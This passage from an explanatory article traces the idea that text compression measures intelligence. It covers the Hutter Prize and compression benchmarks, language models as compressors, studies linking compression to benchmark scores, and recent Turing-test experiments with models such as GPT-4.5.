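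Bowery first wanted a corpus of one terabyte. Mahoney replied that few people had the computing power for that and suggested about a gigabyte. He reasoned that someone who hears 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day hears about 4 gigabytes of text in 20 years, or 1 gigabyte when zipped. Bowery then proposed Wikipedia. In 2006 Mahoney started the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which has no prize money and few restrictions on hardware, and Marcus Hutter put up a €50,000 prize fund for compressing enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file. In 2020 Hutter raised the fund to €500,000 and moved to enwik9, the full billion bytes. An entry that beats the record by 1% wins about 1% of the fund. The eight awards listed on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page total €37,895.

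Both contests count the decompressor's size, so nobody gains by hiding the text inside it. A program may include stored knowledge, such as a dictionary, but this improves its score only if it saves more space than it takes up. *cmix-obias*, a recent Hutter Prize submission, includes a pretrained component whose weights take 23,002 bytes.

As of April 2026, the latest Hutter Prize award was from September 2024, when Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll's fx2-cmix reached 110,793,128 bytes. On the less restricted benchmark, Mahoney ranked nncp first in March 2026 with 107,261,318 bytes, about 0.86 bits per byte. At least two programs had passed it by September 7, when an entry of 105,388,353 bytes (0.84 bits per byte), described in Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026), took second place. By late November, a dozen hybrid compressors, which combine neural networks with other predictors, could beat tufazip's score,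 according to Downing's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (2026).

### The "AI threshold" of 2007

Alexander Ratushnyak won the second Hutter Prize award after compressing enwik8 to 1.319 bits per character. In "Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold", a 2007 story on the technology news site Slashdot, Baldrson compared this result with the human range of 0.6 to 1.3 and predicted that the next winner would probably reach human performance.

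By these numbers, the next winner, Ratushnyak, passed the threshold with 1.278 in 2009 and reached 1.225 in 2017, but neither program could hold a conversation. Mahoney's stricter estimate of 1.1 bpc was no better as a test of AI. A program called durilca'kingsize reached 1.02 bits per byte on enwik9 using prediction by partial match, the same family of methods as the best compressor in the 1999 test.

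The comparison was always loose because nobody had measured how well people predict this file. Shannon's subject guessed only letters and spaces in a biography, whereas a Wikipedia compressor also has to predict capitals, digits and punctuation, which take extra bits. But about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup, by the Hutter Prize FAQ's estimate, and markup is often repetitive and therefore easier to predict. If a quarter of enwik8 were also markup and took 0.5 bits per byte, a score of 1.278 for the whole file would mean about 1.54 for the prose. Several Slashdot readers saw the problem at the time. One pointed out that a program could gain a lot just by modeling the XML, and that much of the recent progress came from people rearranging its dictionary by hand.

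Choosing 1.3 is also a problem because it is the top of a range. A program that gets below it has beaten only the most pessimistic estimate of human ability. Hutter's FAQ says that compressors have already beaten the upper estimate "by far" and takes the lower one, 0.6 bpc, as the human level. Matching that would mean compressing enwik9 to 75 megabytes, and no entry is near that size.

The episode doesn't refute the claim that human-level prediction is enough for conversation, because the programs may not have predicted the prose as well as a person would. But it is a strong reason not to declare that AI has been achieved when a program reaches some fixed number of bits per character. That number depends on the text, the alphabet and how much the predictor has already read, and a contestant can lower it by tuning a program to one file. Fraser suspects that recent entries are overfitted to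 enwik9 in this way, though he exempts the older PAQ8 programs.

### Should large models pay for their size?

Counting a program's size toward its total keeps the contests fair, but it also rules out the programs that predict text best. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, illustrates this with a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits on every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the larger model breaks even only after about 800 terabytes of text. On enwik9 it would save 1.25 megabytes but add a million megabytes to the total. Gwern concludes that the contest is sound in theory but has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years, because AI has improved through huge models and huge amounts of training text.

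Hutter defends the rule by arguing that the usual alternative, testing a model on text kept out of its training data, is easy to corrupt. Much online text exists in several copies, so part of the test may be in the training data without anyone knowing, and a secret test set can leak. Counting the program's size makes it pointless to memorize the answers. He also denies that the rule excludes large neural networks as such. A network can start untrained and learn online. It predicts the next piece of text, the coder encodes that piece, and the network then trains on it before predicting the one after. The decompressor repeats the same training in the same order, so the archive needs the learning program but none of the learned weights.

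The program tufazip, by He, shows how well this can work. Its network has 163 million parameters, which would fill 326 megabytes at two bytes each, three times the size of the whole entry. The entry contains only a much smaller pretrained network, compressed to 4.33 megabytes, which supplies the starting weights. The main network learns everything else during compression, and learns it again during decompression. The method is slow, taking about a week in each direction on two Nvidia B200 graphics processors.

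Such a program could not win the Hutter Prize, which limits entries to one processor core, no graphics processors and less than 10 gigabytes of memory because Hutter wants to reward ideas over spending. One of the most successful early contestants had no computer with a gigabyte of memory, and the nearest with half that was a 20-minute bicycle ride away.

Online learning answers the objection about the size of the network, but not the one about the amount of training data. A program that starts nearly from nothing and trains on one gigabyte is tested on how much it can learn from that gigabyte. Large language models have trained on thousands of times as much text, and Mahoney's roses example was about the knowledge of the world they gain from it. Gwern would test that knowledge by freezing each model and scoring its predictions of Wikipedia edits made afterward, within a fixed computing budget.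 Models could be any size, since they can't have memorized text that didn't exist when they were frozen. Contestants would also receive the reigning champion's predictions and would score only by improving on them.

Gwern's version is fairer for comparing programs with people, because Shannon's subject had decades of reading experience and her score didn't count the knowledge stored in her brain.

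## What large language models show about the claim

Developers train large language models to do what Mahoney's test measures. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The program is minimizing the model's cross entropy on the text, which is also the average code length when arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, call this a "maximum-compression objective".

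The match is not evidence that the 1999 paper influenced the people who built these models. Mahoney noted in his benchmark rationale that speech recognition researchers already compared language models by perplexity, which is a form of cross entropy.

### A language model as a compressor

Delétang and colleagues, who include Marcus Hutter, tested how well such models compress in practice. The largest was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They kept its parameters fixed and used it with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte of data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. Besides enwik9, they tried small grayscale patches of photographs and recordings of people reading aloud. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original:

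| Compressor | enwik9 | Images | Speech | enwik9, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (used in 7zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small neural network (3.2 million parameters) trained on enwik8 | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

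(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the largest model, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla's 8.3% on enwik9 equals 0.66 bits per byte. Its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have seen much of this text before. Memory is less likely to explain its results on images and speech, where it compressed better than PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%), formats designed for those kinds of data. It had little or no experience of either, and picked up the patterns within each 2,048-byte piece. This is good evidence that learning to predict text can build a more general skill at finding patterns.

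Counting the model's size reverses the ranking. At two bytes per parameter, the largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, 140 times the size of the file it compresses. In further tests with small networks, Delétang and colleagues found that each file size had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

The small network in the table also shows that a score on one corpus can be misleading. It compresses Wikipedia much better than LZMA2 does, but it more than doubles the size of the images, which LZMA2 reduces to 58% of their original size.

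Delétang and colleagues also turned compressors into generators, as Mahoney's argument about conversation requires. They gave gzip and Chinchilla the first half of each row of a picture and used their code lengths to generate the rest. Neither produced a coherent picture, though Chinchilla's was much less noisy. Its continuations got worse as they got longer, because each small error became part of the context for the next prediction. Mahoney's proof avoids this problem only because it assumes a perfect predictor, which makes no errors.

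### Better compressors and higher test scores

Mahoney's 1999 experiment had no independent measure of ability to set beside the compression scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, supplied one by using standard tests. They compared 31 publicly available models on 12 benchmarks, and measured compression on recent text from the same three areas:

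- **Knowledge and common sense:** five benchmarks, with 131 million characters of web pages
- **Coding:** three benchmarks, with 98 million characters of code from the website GitHub
- **Mathematics:** four benchmarks, with 101 million characters of mathematics papers

The correlation between a model's average score and its bpc was −0.93, where −1 would mean a perfect straight line. Within each area it was about −0.95. Models typically scored within about 3 percentage points of the fitted line.

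The correlation between compression and test scores depends on how well the compressed text matches the test. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because those models had apparently trained on some of the test questions and scored higher than their compression would predict.

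*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) disputes Huang's straight line for coding. The researchers repeated the earlier comparison with several newer models and found no clear correlation. They then built a broader set of tests, which covered writing, repairing and explaining code in several programming languages, and gave every model a little extra training in the expected answer format. They measured bpc on 17 million characters of newer GitHub code and found a correlation of −0.956 between bpc and the logarithm of the score. On this curve, a given drop in bpc always multiplies the score by the same factor, whereas on Huang's line it always adds the same number of points. Neither pattern can continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%.

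The fit was worse for individual tasks and languages. On one multilingual test, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder model beat the 8-billion-parameter version because it did better in C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues concluded that bpc could not yet replace the benchmarks.

Both studies support the claim that better compression goes with greater ability, at least among language models of the same general kind. They don't show that compression produces the ability. Larger models trained on more text tend both to predict better and to answer more questions correctly, so compression and ability would rise together even if some other effect of scale produced the ability. The studies also give no reason to expect the same relationship in a very different kind of program.

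### Equal compression, unequal ability

The Hutter Prize winner fx2-cmix and the 1-billion-parameter Chinchilla model compress enwik9 almost equally well, to 11.1% and 11.3% of its original size. But fx2-cmix was built for a contest on this one file, while Chinchilla also compresses speech better than FLAC does. The comparison is rough, because only the fx2-cmix figure includes the program's size and Chinchilla was limited to 2,048 bytes of context.

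The gaps among language models are smaller. If models are typically about 3 points off Huang's line, and their deviations are independent, two models with the same bpc will typically differ by about 4 points. DeepSeek's coding models were consistently well above the line. Huang and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained them on private material resembling the tests, but could not confirm it.

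Post-training teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and answer questions, which makes the model more useful but moves its predictions away from ordinary text. Huang and colleagues therefore tested only pretrained models, arguing that post-trained ones are no longer general-purpose compressors. They did not measure how much compression a model loses in post-training. They accepted the common view that a model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, and cited early evidence that pretraining loss predicts later mathematics scores within one family of models.

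Before Xuyang and colleagues gave one model extra training, the scoring program found no usable code in 136 of its answers to a Python test. After the model trained on fewer than 5,000 examples, that number fell to one. The model probably learned little new programming from so few examples, and mostly learned to present its answers properly. Compression may therefore be a better measure of what a model has learned than of what it will do when asked.

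### Patterns and programs

In *SuperARC*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues argue that language models do statistical compression, which exploits frequencies and repeated patterns, rather than algorithmic compression, which looks for a short program that generates the data. For example, gzip finds no pattern in the binary digits of π, though a short program can print any number of them. In the researchers' view, only algorithmic compression shows the grasp of underlying causes that prediction and planning require.

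In one test, language models were given short sequences and asked for a formula to reproduce each one. A correct formula that captured a pattern earned up to full credit. Listing the positions of the 1s earned at most a tenth of that, and printing the sequence at most a hundredth. On 100 binary sequences, the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was correct every time but only listed the positions of the 1s, so it scored 0.042 out of 1.

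This score is less bad than it looks. Most short binary sequences have no description shorter than themselves, so printing the sequence in full is often the best possible answer. The method that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues recommend gets a perfect score, but the test also uses that method to estimate complexity. The newest models in their ranking date from early 2025.

The distinction between the two kinds of compression is also less clear when a contest counts the decompressor's size. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the text, so their total size is an upper limit on the length of the shortest such program. Mahoney designed his benchmark's rules with this in mind. Contestants who found a short program that generates some part of Wikipedia would improve their score by using it.

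A model can apparently seem human without much of whatever the sequence test measures. GPT-4.5 scored 0.042 on that test, but judges in the best-known recent Turing test took it for a person more often than any other model.

### Language models in the imitation game

Jones and Bergen (2024) first ran a two-player version of the Turing test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Each judge talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

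In 2025 they moved to Turing's three-player game. Some models received persona instructions, which told them to adopt a particular human character and style. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports the results:

| System | Persona instructions | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | no | 38% |
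| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | no | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Nearly 500 people took part in the experiments, some of them students at the university and others recruited online. The students were slightly better judges, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. The researchers also ran a separate replication with 15-minute conversations. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

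A machine that talked exactly like a person would be judged the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was chosen 73% of the time, so the judges were responding to a real difference between the two players and misreading it. Anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. Mahoney's 1999 argument allows for such a win by an imperfect predictor. Bergen attributed the models' wins to humanlike mistakes rather than to displays of knowledge.

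The persona instructions doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without changing its parameters, so the model's compression score on a standard text would have been the same in both conditions. Using instructions is compatible with Mahoney's argument, since his formula bases each answer on everything that came before it. A predictor trained on the work of millions of writers needs some indication of which one to imitate.

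Post-training is a bigger departure. The experiment had no purely pretrained model, so neither GPT-4.5's success nor GPT-4o's failure shows whether text prediction alone is enough. GPT-4o is almost certainly a better predictor than the GPT-3 models that had already beaten people at guessing tokens, but post-training had given it the manner of a helpful assistant, which is easy to recognize. Meta has released both pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, so researchers could test the question directly by putting both versions of one model through the game and a compression test.

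People had written the persona instructions, and Bergen suggested that the models were less able to work out for themselves how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of this help. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the participants received and had it write its own instructions, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. They ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to do worse than it would in English. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judgments based on slang, spelling and other features of language were wrong more often than right.

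Segersven and Henttonen counted the result as a pass because the judges did not do significantly better than chance. That is a lenient standard with only 36 games, because the results are also compatible with judges who are correct about two-thirds of the time.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that success in short, simple games shows only that people can optimize a model for an easy version of the test, on which human judges do badly. Even 15 minutes with an untrained judge falls far short of unlimited questioning, which only a perfect predictor is sure to survive. But the results now come from more than one laboratory and more than one kind of task. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 comparisons with 1,916 human judges, on tasks that included conversation, describing images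 and estimating colors.

### How much text is enough?

While working on his dissertation, Mahoney plotted the size of more than 30 published language models against their performance. He extended the trend to Shannon's range for human prediction and estimated that solving AI would take 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text. He noted that this agreed with Turing's unexplained guess of 10⁹ bits of memory. He later cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that a person's long-term memory holds about 10⁹ bits.

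This has held up fairly well as a forecast of when programs would reach Shannon's range. The compressor tufazip scores within that range after learning almost entirely from enwik9, which is 10⁹ bytes of Wikipedia, though Shannon measured the range on other text. But a program trained only on an encyclopedia has seen very little conversation, so it would be a poor candidate for the imitation game.

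The models that passed the game used far more text than Mahoney estimated. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 trillion characters, which is 6,000 times the top of his range. That was enough with current methods, but a better method might need less. By Mahoney's estimates, people learn language from an amount within his range, but they also learn by seeing and doing, which a text predictor cannot do.

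Mahoney was less successful with a related prediction, that a benchmark larger than a gigabyte would lead to "inferior models", which would count sentences and need unnecessarily large training sets. The training sets did become enormous, but the models trained on them were much better and do far more than count sentences. By late 2026, language models were writing large programs and solving open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in their training text.

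In 2023 Mahoney said that his benchmark's results were "now paying off", since its top compressors used neural networks like those in the new language models. Data compression and language modeling had come to share a method, though one may not have learned it from the other. In *The Future of AI*, Mahoney (2025) restated his 1999 claim as "all you need to pass the Turing test is text prediction".

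In the same essay he wrote that prediction measures intelligence, but denied that intelligence is "a point on a line", because computers have long been smarter than people on some tests. Yet a single compression ratio would rank all systems on one line. In Huang's results, how well models compressed code closely tracked their coding scores but was a much poorer guide to their general knowledge. This suggests that predicting different kinds of text measures different abilities, which would make the essay's two statements easier to reconcile.
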